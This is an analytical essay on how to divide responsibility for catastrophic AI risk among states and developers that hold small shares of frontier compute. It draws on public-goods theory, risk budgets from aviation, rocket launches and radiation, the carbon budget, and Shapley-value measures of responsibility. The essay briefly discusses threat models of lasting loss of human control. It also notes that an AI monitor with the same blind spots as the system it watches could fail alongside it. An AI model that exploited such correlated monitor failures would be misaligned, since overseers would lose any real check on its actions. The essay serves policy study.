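# Dividing Responsibility for Catastrophic AI Risk Among Actors with Small Shares

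## The question, the actors and their shares

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to mass death, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control. It comes mainly from the most capable models, which take huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run. The computing power of these chips, known as frontier compute, is mostly in the United States and China, with China far behind. Almost every other state and almost every AI company is a small-share actor, meaning that it holds only a small part of the world's frontier compute or capability. A catastrophe could still affect all of them. Philosophers and economists have long asked how to divide a burden among parties who contribute very unequally to a common danger, especially climate change, and the same question now applies to AI.

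Suppose a country has about one per cent of the world's AI computing power. A European state with several large data centres could plausibly hold that much, since Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's place in AI, assumes that the whole continent holds roughly 5 per cent. Other governments ask the country to join an agreement that would require it to test large models before their release, pay towards international safety research and turn away some data-centre investment. Its technology minister asks why it should join, since the other 99 per cent of the computing power would keep running even if the country switched off every chip it has. And if the large powers make AI safe, the country's citizens will be safe too, whether or not it joins.

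The minister's argument is not stupid, and most governments could make it. Does an actor with such a small share owe anything towards limiting the risk, and if so, how much compared with everyone else?

### What there is to divide

"Sharing responsibility" for a danger can mean dividing permission to create risk, the burden of preventing harm, or blame and liability for harm. Dividing permission means deciding who may train and run which models, and on how much compute, if the world accepts only a limited total risk (a risk budget). Prevention takes money and means giving up opportunities, such as the data centre that the minister's country would have to turn away. Dividing liability means deciding who pays compensation or faces punishment after an accident or attack.

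An actor's shares of permission, cost and blame can differ. An agreement could give the one-per-cent country a generous permission, because it has used so little so far, and ask it to pay only a little. The same agreement could hold the country fully liable if a laboratory on its soil released a model that someone then used to make a weapon. The minister complains about cost, but the reason given, that the country did little to create the danger, is more naturally an argument about blame.

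"Responsible" has two senses here. Backward-looking responsibility concerns what someone has already done, including who caused the harm, who was at fault and who must make up for it. Forward-looking responsibility is a task of bringing something about or preventing it, and it can fall to people who caused nothing. A lifeguard, for example, has a responsibility to a swimmer in trouble without having pushed anyone into the water. So "we did not cause this" may fully answer a demand for compensation but only partly answer a request for help.

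The forward-looking sense of responsibility has to matter more for catastrophic risk than for ordinary accidents. A car maker that expects to pay damages has a reason to build safer cars. But after human extinction there would be no claimant and no court, and after a lasting loss of human control there might be no one able to enforce a judgment. Even a lesser catastrophe could cause damages exceeding everything the responsible company owns. Liability can still help with smaller harms along the way, but a small-share actor has to fulfil any duties it has concerning the worst outcomes before they occur.

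### Safety as a public good

The minister's second point, that the country will be safe anyway if others act, is the textbook problem of public goods. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues classify a good as public if it is non-rivalrous, meaning one party's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning its provider cannot keep others from using it. Their examples include a stable climate and the eradication of a disease, and they ask whether protection from the dangers of advanced AI is also a public good. The case is strong where the danger is a global catastrophe, since nobody can prevent extinction only for the countries that pay, and protecting one country leaves no less protection for the others.

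Suppose a safety measure costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, spread evenly over the world's people. A country with 1 per cent of the population would gain $10 million from the measure but lose $90 million overall if it paid for it alone, so it has no incentive to do so. If a hundred such countries each paid $1 million, each would get $10 million of benefit. But each would do better still by free-riding, which means letting the other ninety-nine cover the cost, and if they all do this, nobody pays and the harm is not prevented. Blomquist and colleagues point out that companies are in the same position, since the firm bears the cost of safety and most of the benefit goes to others.

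By contrast, a country that would suffer a fifth of the harm gains 200 million from the same measure and has reason to pay for it alone. The economist Mancur Olson called such actors a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers may act this way on AI safety, for instance by setting standards that mainly serve themselves. They add that powers acting alone may also intensify the race between them, and they warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not weaken the accountability of the leading developers and states.

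The minister's use of this reasoning needs two qualifications. First, the country's own gain depends on its share of the harm, not its share of the chips, so a populous country with hardly any data centres has a great deal to lose. Second, permission to create risk is more like ocean fish stocks than a public good. Under a fixed limit, any risk one actor takes leaves less for the others, and it is hard to exclude anyone.

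### Who has the compute

The newest estimate by country comes from the research group Epoch AI, which uses customs records and production data. According to a figure in its *Geopolitics of AI* dated 27 October 2026, 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries together have some 18 per cent. If eighteen countries each held one per cent and each had a sound excuse, the excuses would together cover more compute than China, the world's second AI power, holds.

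The American share of newly supplied compute is growing. It was 60 to 63 per cent in 2022 to 2024, about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to yearly Epoch AI figures reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

Other counts differ, sometimes by a lot. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that, among the supercomputers in its dataset, 75 per cent of performance was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* puts the two countries' combined share of AI data-centre capacity at more than 90 per cent. Estimates vary most for China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. Another Epoch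 AI estimate suggests that smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute. Europe 2031 calculates that China's share is around 5 per cent by chip performance but 11.5 per cent by electrical power, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work. A share reported as "about one per cent" could therefore easily be half or twice that.

The main difficulty with companies is that one firm often owns the chips and another uses them. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models, own very little and rent from these and other cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts use instead of ownership.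 Its figures for December 2025 are below, in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The last column divides each median by 16 million, Epoch AI's reference figure for all the AI compute then in operation.

| Developer | Compute in use (median) | 90% interval | Rough share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
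| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

Even the largest developer used only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it too could call its share small. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that all five together probably used less than half. The rest goes to smaller language-model companies, people running models they have downloaded, and uses such as video generation and choosing what appears in social-media feeds. Much of that has little to do with catastrophe, so a share of all AI compute is only a rough measure of a share of the dangerous uses.

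These proportions may not last. OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. In a simple illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power between them and quadruple it every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would reach about 80 per cent within five years.

### How far behind the others are

A small share of compute might matter less if it kept an actor well away from dangerous capabilities. The evidence on this comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's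 Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and has grown by a day each day since. Raschka also notes that the leading laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

Epoch AI's own index gives a somewhat longer lag, an average of four months since January 2026. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, one of the abilities that matter most for large-scale harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an estimate from 16 October 2026 that the best open-weight model at such tasks, GLM-5.3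 from the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed the closed frontier by six to seven months.

A half-year lag gives little protection. In a separate test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks. It did this for six releases, at roughly 1,000 dollars each. A developer can also get this close to the frontier with much less money. Epoch AI puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. An actor's share of capability can differ greatly from its share of compute, so an actor that looks negligible by compute may not be negligible by capability.

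### States, developers and suppliers

"Small-share actor" covers parties in quite different positions, most of them states. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* uses "middle powers" for advanced economies without a strong independent position in AI, roughly the G20 countries minus the United States and China. Well over a hundred poorer states have almost no frontier compute. The Tony Blair Institute expects that most countries will never be able to build or sustain frontier AI infrastructure on their own. These countries can still pass laws, admit or refuse data centres, and spend public money on safety.

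Unlike a middle power, a small developer has no legal authority over anyone. It also has little compute, but it may train a model a few months behind the best and publish it for anyone to copy. It would then contribute to the risk more directly than a middle power usually does.

Some suppliers own few AI chips, but few of those chips would exist without them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that almost all the computing power behind notable models flows through a single chip foundry in Taiwan. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names three main bottlenecks in AI chip production: advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins a chip's parts, and high-bandwidth memory. A country that hosts one of these steps can have considerable leverage over everyone else's compute even if its own share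 is tiny. If the minister's country were one of them, "we have only one per cent" would be true but would omit that leverage, the most important fact about its position.

### How large the whole is

Experts disagree widely about the size of the total risk. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI leading to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though about two thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The answers date from late 2023, before the much more capable models of 2025 and 2026, and there is no track record against which to check them. The disagreement bears more on how much to spend in total than on how to divide the spending. Two ministers who put the risk at one in ten and one in ten thousand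 could agree on each actor's share and still disagree about whether to spend anything.

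## What a shared risk budget would be, and whether AI risk fits one

Two ministers who disagree about the size of the risk could still agree on a risk threshold, a stated limit on how much of it they will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines such thresholds by the likelihood and severity of harm and collects examples from other industries. For example, UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million.

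A risk budget sets a threshold for total risk and divides it into allowances for each activity or actor. The allowances may not add up to more than the total, so if the total is B and ten developers hold allowances r₁ to r₁₀, then r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀ ≤ B. The allowances therefore have to shrink as the number of developers grows. If every developer instead had the same fixed threshold, such as one in a thousand, the world's total risk would depend on how many developers there were.

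### Budgets that stop at one company

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safety measures. Ability is easier to test than risk. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies keep relying mainly on capability thresholds for now and use risk thresholds to help decide where to set them.

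Some researchers propose starting from an amount of risk, but they apply it to one developer or one system. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) begins with a "risk tolerance", ideally a probability multiplied by a severity over a period of time. One of its examples is a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer then works backwards to things it can measure. It sets one level for a sign of danger, such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and another for a sign of protection, such as how often its safeguards stop misuse. Once the model's score passes the first level, the safeguards must reach the second to keep the risk within the tolerance.

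Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems. They think regulators should set it through democratic processes, as regulators do in aviation. Since no regulator was doing so for AI, they asked each developer to set and publish its own tolerance in the meantime. These separate tolerances can add up to more risk than society would accept. If society would accept a 1 per cent risk a year from all AI, and ten developers each adopt 1 per cent as their own limit, the total can come close to 10 per cent a year.

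Banerjee and Raju (2026) divide a budget more literally in *CENTRY*, which proposes a system for monitoring an AI system in use. CENTRY sets separate allowances for risk from the training data, the hardware and the model itself. If any one of them exceeds its allowance, corrective action follows, even when the other two are within theirs. Banerjee and Raju warn that the split is a working convention, because the three sources interact and the AI system's behaviour alone may not reveal how much risk comes from each. Companies sharing a budget would face the same difficulty, but CENTRY's budget covers only one AI system.

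Very little exists for measuring risk across the whole industry. Ziosi and colleagues list as an open problem how to measure risk in a way that shows how it builds up across developers. When they discuss adding risks together, they mean the different dangers of a single system, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and they find that developers' safety frameworks often leave out even that sum. Part of the problem is that many developers estimate only the risk a model adds to a baseline, often their competitors' models, so each can report a small increase while the total risk climbs.

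### How other fields divide a total

Aircraft engineers have been dividing a total allowable risk among possible failures since the 1960s. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for aircraft makers from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the history. When British regulators certified Concorde, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so they set a ceiling of one such accident per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Checking that all possible faults together stayed under this ceiling proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred failure conditions that could cause a catastrophe and gave each an equal share of the total, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

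The equal split was meant to save work, not to be fair, and it depends on a guess about how many such conditions an aircraft has. If an aircraft had two hundred, all at their limit, the total would be double. The regulators also did not rely on the number alone. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is, and the FAA adds that meeting the figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The FAA also says that the figures are not goals for the accident rate. Because the limit applies per flight hour, it does not cap accidents worldwide, and twice as much flying at the same standard brings twice as many expected accidents.

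US rocket launch operators once had to keep the expected number of public casualties below 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and distant blast effects. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined. The new limit is slightly looser than the old ones, which added up to 90 in a million. It is also more flexible, because a launch with almost no toxic risk can now have more debris risk.

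The FAA states the new limit to one significant digit, so a calculated risk of 149 in a million passes. ACTA, a firm that builds tools for this kind of analysis, objected that this effectively raised the limit by half. The FAA answered that nobody can estimate launch risk that precisely. The Delta II rocket had failed nine times in 227 launches, and valid methods still put its chance of failure anywhere from under 2 per cent to over 4 per cent. Since estimates can differ by more than a factor of two even after 227 launches, it is hard to see how anyone could divide the risk of an AI catastrophe, which has never happened, into tenths of a per cent.

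The launch rules also show that the boundaries between budgets matter. The FAA gave launch and re-entry separate budgets. ACTA pointed out that neither covered a spacecraft that failed in orbit and later fell back to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, explaining that the law lets it license only deliberate re-entries. Later, SpaceX asked for two limits of 1 in 10,000 instead of one for certain Starship flights, according to the FAA's *Waiver of Launch Collective Risk Limit for a Near-Orbital Trajectory*. That would allow each flight up to twice the risk. AI developers would have a similar incentive to count one release as two. Some AI dangers, such as those that arise when several companies' systems interact, could also fall between budgets.

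The 1 in 10,000 limit still applies to each launch. The current *Safety criteria* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, also cap the risk to any one member of the public at one in a million per launch, but they set no yearly limit on total risk. A thousand launches at the 1 in 10,000 limit would cause an expected 0.1 casualties, and ten thousand would cause one. In 2016 the FAA said it would review that limit from time to time, partly based on the number of launches.

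Airlines therefore don't share a total with one another, and neither do launch companies, but operators of radiation sources do, in a way. The International Commission on Radiological Protection's *Dose limits* recommends that a member of the public receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from planned activities, apart from special circumstances. The limit applies to the person's combined exposure, so someone who received half a millisievert a year from each of three nearby facilities would be over it, although each facility alone would be under it. Regulators therefore hold a single source to a lower figure, called a dose constraint, to leave room for the others. Of the three cases, this is the closest to what a shared AI budget would need, because unrelated operators have to stay under one limit together.

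### Ten developers and one per cent

Suppose, for illustration, that governments set such a ceiling for AI by agreeing to keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1 per cent a year, and that ten developers build systems that could cause one. Suppose too that the ten risks are independent, so a failure at one developer doesn't change the chance of a failure at another. If each developer runs a yearly risk p, the chance that all ten get through the year safely is (1 − p)¹⁰, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p ≈ 0.001, so each developer may run a risk of about 0.1 per cent a year.

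Now ten more companies enter the field, each with the same 0.1 per cent risk as the first ten. The total becomes 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰, or about 2 per cent, so the world's risk has doubled even though no company has exceeded its allowance. To get back to 1 per cent, all twenty would have to cut their risk to about 0.05 per cent each, which means the first ten would have to halve theirs because others entered. Governments could instead have kept part of the budget for newcomers, or they could turn newcomers away. Which of these is fair depends on the principle for dividing the total, but a shared budget needs some rule about entry.

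Developers' risks are probably not independent, although assuming that they are makes the total easier to calculate. The leading developers build on much the same research and run similar tests, and several of them rent computing power from the same cloud companies. In the extreme case, every system contains the same hidden flaw from a common training method, and the flaw has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Either all ten systems fail or none does, so the total risk is 0.1 per cent rather than about 1 per cent. Adding ten more developers with the same flaw or removing one would not change that total, but a fix that everyone adopted would eliminate the risk. In a middle case, half of each developer's 0.1 per cent comes from the common flaw and half from its own mistakes. The total is then about 0.55 per cent for ten developers and just over 1 per cent for twenty.

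However closely the failures are linked, the chance that at least one happens cannot be greater than the sum of their separate chances. If ten actors each have an allowance of 0.1 per cent, the total risk is at most 1 per cent, provided that every catastrophe counts against somebody's allowance and no actor's actual risk exceeds its allowance.

Shared causes of failure make risk estimates less accurate. A developer may reach its allowance of 0.1 per cent only because one safeguard backs up another. Suppose its own controls fail one time in 20 and an outside monitor fails one time in 50. If the two are independent, both fail one time in 1,000, or 0.1 per cent. But if the monitor is itself an AI model with the same blind spots, both could fail together as often as one time in 50, and the true risk would be twenty times the allowance. The FAA warns aircraft designers about the same mistake.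 Safety assessments often assume that failures are independent, so it wants designers to study whether an event such as a fire or a maintenance error could disable several systems at once.

Errors in the estimates can have a common cause too. If all ten developers use a method that puts the risk at a tenth of its true size, each developer that estimates its risk at 0.1 per cent really runs a risk of 1 per cent, and the total is about 9.6 per cent. Independent mistakes by ten teams would probably cancel out in part, but a shared mistake would not, and comparing the developers' figures would not reveal it.

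### The comparison with carbon

The best-known shared budget is the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit while keeping global warming within a chosen limit. E-International Relations' *The Global Philosophy of the (Global) Carbon Budget* describes it as scarce, so each country's emissions leave less for the others. Its size depends mainly on the temperature limit and on how sure people want to be of staying within it, for instance 50 or 66 per cent. Scientists use this probability only once, to convert the temperature limit into tonnes, and after that everybody counts tonnes.

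Permission to create AI risk works the same way under a fixed ceiling, but AI risk is harder to measure and add up than carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and an inspector can calculate emissions from the fuel burned. No instrument can detect a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable and warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. A shared budget would probably strengthen that incentive, because a developer with a low estimate could do more within its allowance, while everyone would be exposed to the harm if the estimate were wrong. Tonnes can also simply be added together, whereas adding probabilities gives only a rough total, when they are small, and requires knowing how the risks depend on one another.

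A risk budget also works differently from a carbon budget over time. A country that emits its whole share of the carbon budget this year has nothing left for next year, unless it can remove carbon from the air. If a developer runs a 0.1 per cent risk this year and nothing happens, that particular danger has usually passed, and a yearly allowance renews the next year. This makes a yearly budget look smaller than it is. A 1 per cent risk every year comes to nearly 10 per cent over a decade and about 63 per cent over a century. To keep the risk for the whole century at 1 per cent, the yearly total would have to be about 0.01 per cent. Whoever sets the budget therefore has to choose a period as well as a number, and a government planning for one term will accept 1 per cent a year much more readily than one planning for its citizens' grandchildren.

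Some AI risk does behave more like carbon. If a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model, it cannot take them back, and the risk recurs each year while people keep copies and defences against the model remain weak. The release uses up part of the budget in each of those years, leaving less for developers, including those that do not exist yet.

A workable AI budget would therefore need a measure that inspectors can check in place of the probability, just as climate budgets use tonnes of emissions in place of degrees of warming. The obvious candidates are limits on training compute, limits on capabilities and lists of required safeguards, though these are poorer substitutes than tonnes. Koessler and colleagues regard training compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, useful mainly as a first filter, and capabilities as a better proxy. A country could stay within such limits and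 still misjudge the danger, but other countries could at least verify that it had complied.

### Who may set the total

Even with a perfect unit, someone would have to choose the total. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate body to do this, which is plausible for rocket launches. Congress gave the FAA its authority, and the agency published its proposal and answered the nine parties that commented on it. An AI catastrophe, however, could kill people in countries that have no vote in Washington or Beijing and prevent future generations from existing. A government has no obvious authority to accept that risk on their behalf, and a company has even less. Consent is an established way to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and Koessler and colleagues list it alongside thresholds. If everyone at risk must consent, the total has to be zero or as close to zero as possible.

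Ordinary safety standards support the same conclusion without any appeal to consent. A 1 per cent yearly chance of human extinction would give every person on Earth a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying from it that year. This is a hundred times the level that UK regulators treat as unacceptable for a nuclear plant. To keep everyone's risk at the "broadly acceptable" level of one in a million, ten developers would have to share that limit, at about one in 10 million each.

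One objection to requiring everyone's consent is that it would also have stopped aviation and rocket launches, which endanger people on the ground who never agreed to the risk. Refusing to build advanced AI may also carry risks that nobody has consented to, if such systems would have helped to prevent pandemics or other disasters. These are good reasons not to insist on zero risk, but poor reasons to accept a risk of 1 per cent. Someone living under a flight path faces a tiny risk and usually benefits from aviation, and if a crash kills them, society survives to investigate it and ground the fleet.

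Another reply is that setting a budget does not approve the risk below it. Regulators in several industries combine a limit with a duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even below the limit. On this view, governments that forbid a risk above 1 per cent have not approved a risk of 1 per cent, just as a speed limit does not make it acceptable to drive at that speed in fog. This is a fair account of a threshold, but it suits a shared budget less well, because a shared budget is divided into allowances, and a company that holds an allowance will probably treat it as permission.

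The strongest argument for setting a total is that the risk does not fall to zero without one. Campos and colleagues observe that developers already set a tolerance implicitly, through the safeguards they choose, and that most outsiders cannot tell what it is. The objection that nobody has the authority to accept a catastrophic risk for everyone applies more strongly to a handful of companies accepting it now than to many governments negotiating a low total.

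Climate talks suggest what such a negotiation can do for weak states. At Copenhagen in 2009, states kept to a 2°C limit on warming, although the Alliance of Small Island States wanted a stricter one. The alliance represents 44 mostly developing countries that rising seas threatened to submerge. It continued to press for 1.5°C, and in the Paris Agreement of 2015 states promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C. The minister's country is in a similar position, since it contributes little to the danger and has a great deal to lose. Joining would give it a place in the negotiations where others fix the total, and that reason to join does not depend on the size of its share.

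Together with ordinary safety standards, the consent objection pushes the total risk budget far below 1 per cent, to levels nobody can yet measure, though it does not show that the total should be exactly zero. There would then be little permission to divide, so how to divide it would matter much less, and governments would mostly argue about the cost of prevention, which the minister does not want to pay. According to E-International Relations, the climate justice debate has already made this shift. As the remaining carbon budget shrank, attention moved from who may emit what is left to who should pay for the technology and help that poorer countries need.

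## Measuring an actor's share of the risk

Whether governments end up dividing a small amount of permitted risk or a large cost, many of them will want each actor's part to reflect how much of the danger it creates. That depends partly on how much compute the actor has, but also on what it does with its chips, how careful it is and what everyone else is doing. The minister's figure of one per cent measures only the country's share of the world's AI compute.

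Research progress falls less than proportionally with compute. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, an economic model of competing laboratories, assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute put into it. A laboratory with 1 per cent of a rival's research compute would then work at a tenth of the rival's pace, if it had equally capable models to help it. The one-tenth figure depends on the square-root assumption, but any rule with diminishing returns would put the smaller laboratory's pace above 1 per cent of its rival's.

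An actor's share of the risk depends on its safeguards as well as its compute. One company may test its models for months and guard them closely, while another with the same number of chips publishes its model weights without testing. After publication the model runs on other people's chips, so the publisher's own compute doesn't show how much harm can follow.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is an actor's proportion of some input, such as compute, money or the number of large models trained. Inspectors can check it, and all actors' proportions add up to 100 per cent. However, it leaves out everything discussed in the last two paragraphs.

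An actor's marginal contribution is the total risk minus the risk that would remain if that actor alone dropped out. It depends heavily on which other actors are present. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they use inconsistent baselines. Some measure a new model's added risk against a world without modern AI, and others against a world that already has the most dangerous models available.

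The Shapley value averages over all of those baselines instead of choosing one. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that economists designed it to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it together. If the actors arrive one at a time, an actor's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the total on arrival, taken over every possible order of arrival. If v(S) is the risk when only the group S is active, actor i's value is the average of v(S with i) − v(S), where S is whoever arrived before i. The values always add up to the total, and an actor that adds nothing in any order has a value of zero.

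In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern proposed the fourth measure, the degree of responsibility. For an event that has happened, an actor's degree is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make the actor's choice decisive. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters was decisive and has degree 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6. Anyone who did not help cause the event has degree 0.

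### Three developers and one catastrophe

The AI researcher David Krueger criticized the use of marginal risk in a post on the forum LessWrong called *marginal risk is bs*. He estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total risk. A commenter gave an example in which it is far smaller.

Suppose that each of three developers independently has an 80 per cent chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and that each such system has a 90 per cent chance of being fatal. Only the first system built matters, because it will either kill everyone or prevent later dangerous ones. The chance that nobody builds one is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance that somebody does is 99.2 per cent, and the risk of catastrophe is 0.992 × 0.9, or 89.28 per cent. With two developers, the risk would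 be 0.96 × 0.9, or 86.4 per cent. Since the three developers are identical, each one's marginal contribution is 2.88 percentage points, whereas an equal split of the total would give each 29.76 points.

The three marginal contributions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total. That is the chance that exactly one developer builds a system and it proves fatal (3 × 0.8 × 0.04 × 0.9). The other 80.64 points come from cases in which at least two developers build one, so removing any one developer would not reduce the danger. No developer's marginal contribution includes these cases, although the developers jointly cause them.

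Adding the developers one at a time accounts for the missing points. The first to arrive adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, for a total of 89.28. Each developer is equally likely to be first, second or third, so each has a Shapley value of (72 + 14.4 + 2.88) ÷ 3 = 29.76, which is the equal split. Krueger accepted that the original estimate was naive and added a footnote explaining that it overstates marginal risk because several developers may each be enough to cause the disaster and because their risks are correlated. Krueger also noted an effect in the other direction, that more developers mean fiercer competition.

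Now suppose one of the three developers is small, with a 10 per cent chance of building the system instead of 80. The total risk becomes (1 − 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9) × 0.9, or 86.76 per cent, only 0.36 points more than the two large developers create without it. The small developer would create a risk of 9 per cent if it were the only developer, and would add 1.8 points if there were already one large developer. Its Shapley value is the average of 9, 1.8 and 0.36, or 3.72 points, which leaves 41.52 for each large developer. For the proportional measure, the table assumes that the small developer uses 2 per cent of the three developers' total compute.

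| Measure | Small developer's share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of compute | 1.74 points | How much of the resource does it hold? |
| Marginal contribution | 0.36 points | How much would the risk fall if it alone stopped? |
| Risk if it acted alone | 9 points | How dangerous is its project in itself? |
| Shapley value | 3.72 points | How much of the total is its part, if the parts must add up? |
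| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1/2 or 1/3 | After a catastrophe, how close was it to being decisive? |

The small developer's degree of responsibility depends on what happened. Suppose that the systems share a flaw, so that if one is fatal, all are. The small developer's degree would be 1 if it alone had built a system, 1/2 if one large developer had built one too, and 1/3 if both had. It would be 0 if the small developer had built nothing. Averaged over everything that could happen, the degree is 0.0372, which is also the small developer's Shapley value. The two measures agree here because any one system would have been enough to cause the catastrophe, and in that case both give equal shares to the developers that built one. They differ for the 11–0 vote in the election, where each voter has a Shapley value of 1/11 and a degree of responsibility of 1/6, so the Shapley values add up to 1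 and the degrees to nearly 2.

An average of this kind is close to what Chockler and Halpern call blame, the degree of responsibility an actor should have expected from what it knew before acting. In their example of a firing squad, nobody knows which of the ten rifles holds the one live bullet. After they fire, the marksman who had the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0, but each has a blame of 1/10. Developers who all train models by a method that might fail are in the same position, and the one whose model fails may have been no more careless than the others.

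A small-share actor that wants a light burden will cite its marginal contribution to the risk, and its critics will cite the risk it would create alone. Both figures are correct, but the marginal contribution, here 0.36 points, is a poor basis for dividing the burden. If each of the three actors took responsibility only for its marginal contribution, together they would cover 26.28 of the 86.76 points, and no one would be responsible for the rest. Whether a small marginal contribution excuses an actor is a separate question.

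### Actors who need each other

Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total. Chockler and Halpern describe a porch that can bear 999 pounds. One person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it, another dumps 100, and it collapses. It would have stood without either load, so each person's marginal contribution is the whole collapse. Dividing by weight gives shares of 90 and 10 per cent, while the Shapley value gives each person half, because in either order the second load brings the porch down. The paper also gives 1/2 as the degree of responsibility, but by its own definition both people were decisive and have degree 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting actors by size to reflect the feeling that the person who dumped 900 pounds did more.

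Chip suppliers are in a similar position to the second dumper. Suppose either of two developers could build a catastrophic system, but only with chips from the same supplier. The supplier adds nothing if it joins first, but makes the catastrophe possible if it joins second or third, so its Shapley value is two thirds, against one sixth for each developer. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) discusses three players with this structure. It translates the degree of responsibility into its own terms, finds that all three players would get 1/2, and objects that this ignores that one player belongs to both of the pairs that could cause the result. A country that hosts a chip bottleneck could therefore have the largest Shapley value while owning almost no AI compute.

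Many people will find that result unfair to the supplier, which also made every harmless use of AI possible and may have broken no rule. The Shapley value measures how much each actor contributed to causing the harm, regardless of fault. Still, courts face comparable problems when one person's act makes another's more harmful. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) reports that Ferey and Dehez applied the Shapley value to injury cases in which the damage from each act depended on earlier ones, and that the results seemed to fit some case law.

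The harder problem with Shapley values is estimating the risks they depend on. Calculating them for ten developers requires knowing the risk for each of the 1,024 possible groups, counting the empty one, and nobody can reliably estimate the risk for even one group. So Shapley values are more useful for showing roughly how far a marginal figure understates an actor's part than for calculating exactly what each actor owes.

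### Total effort, weakest link and best effort

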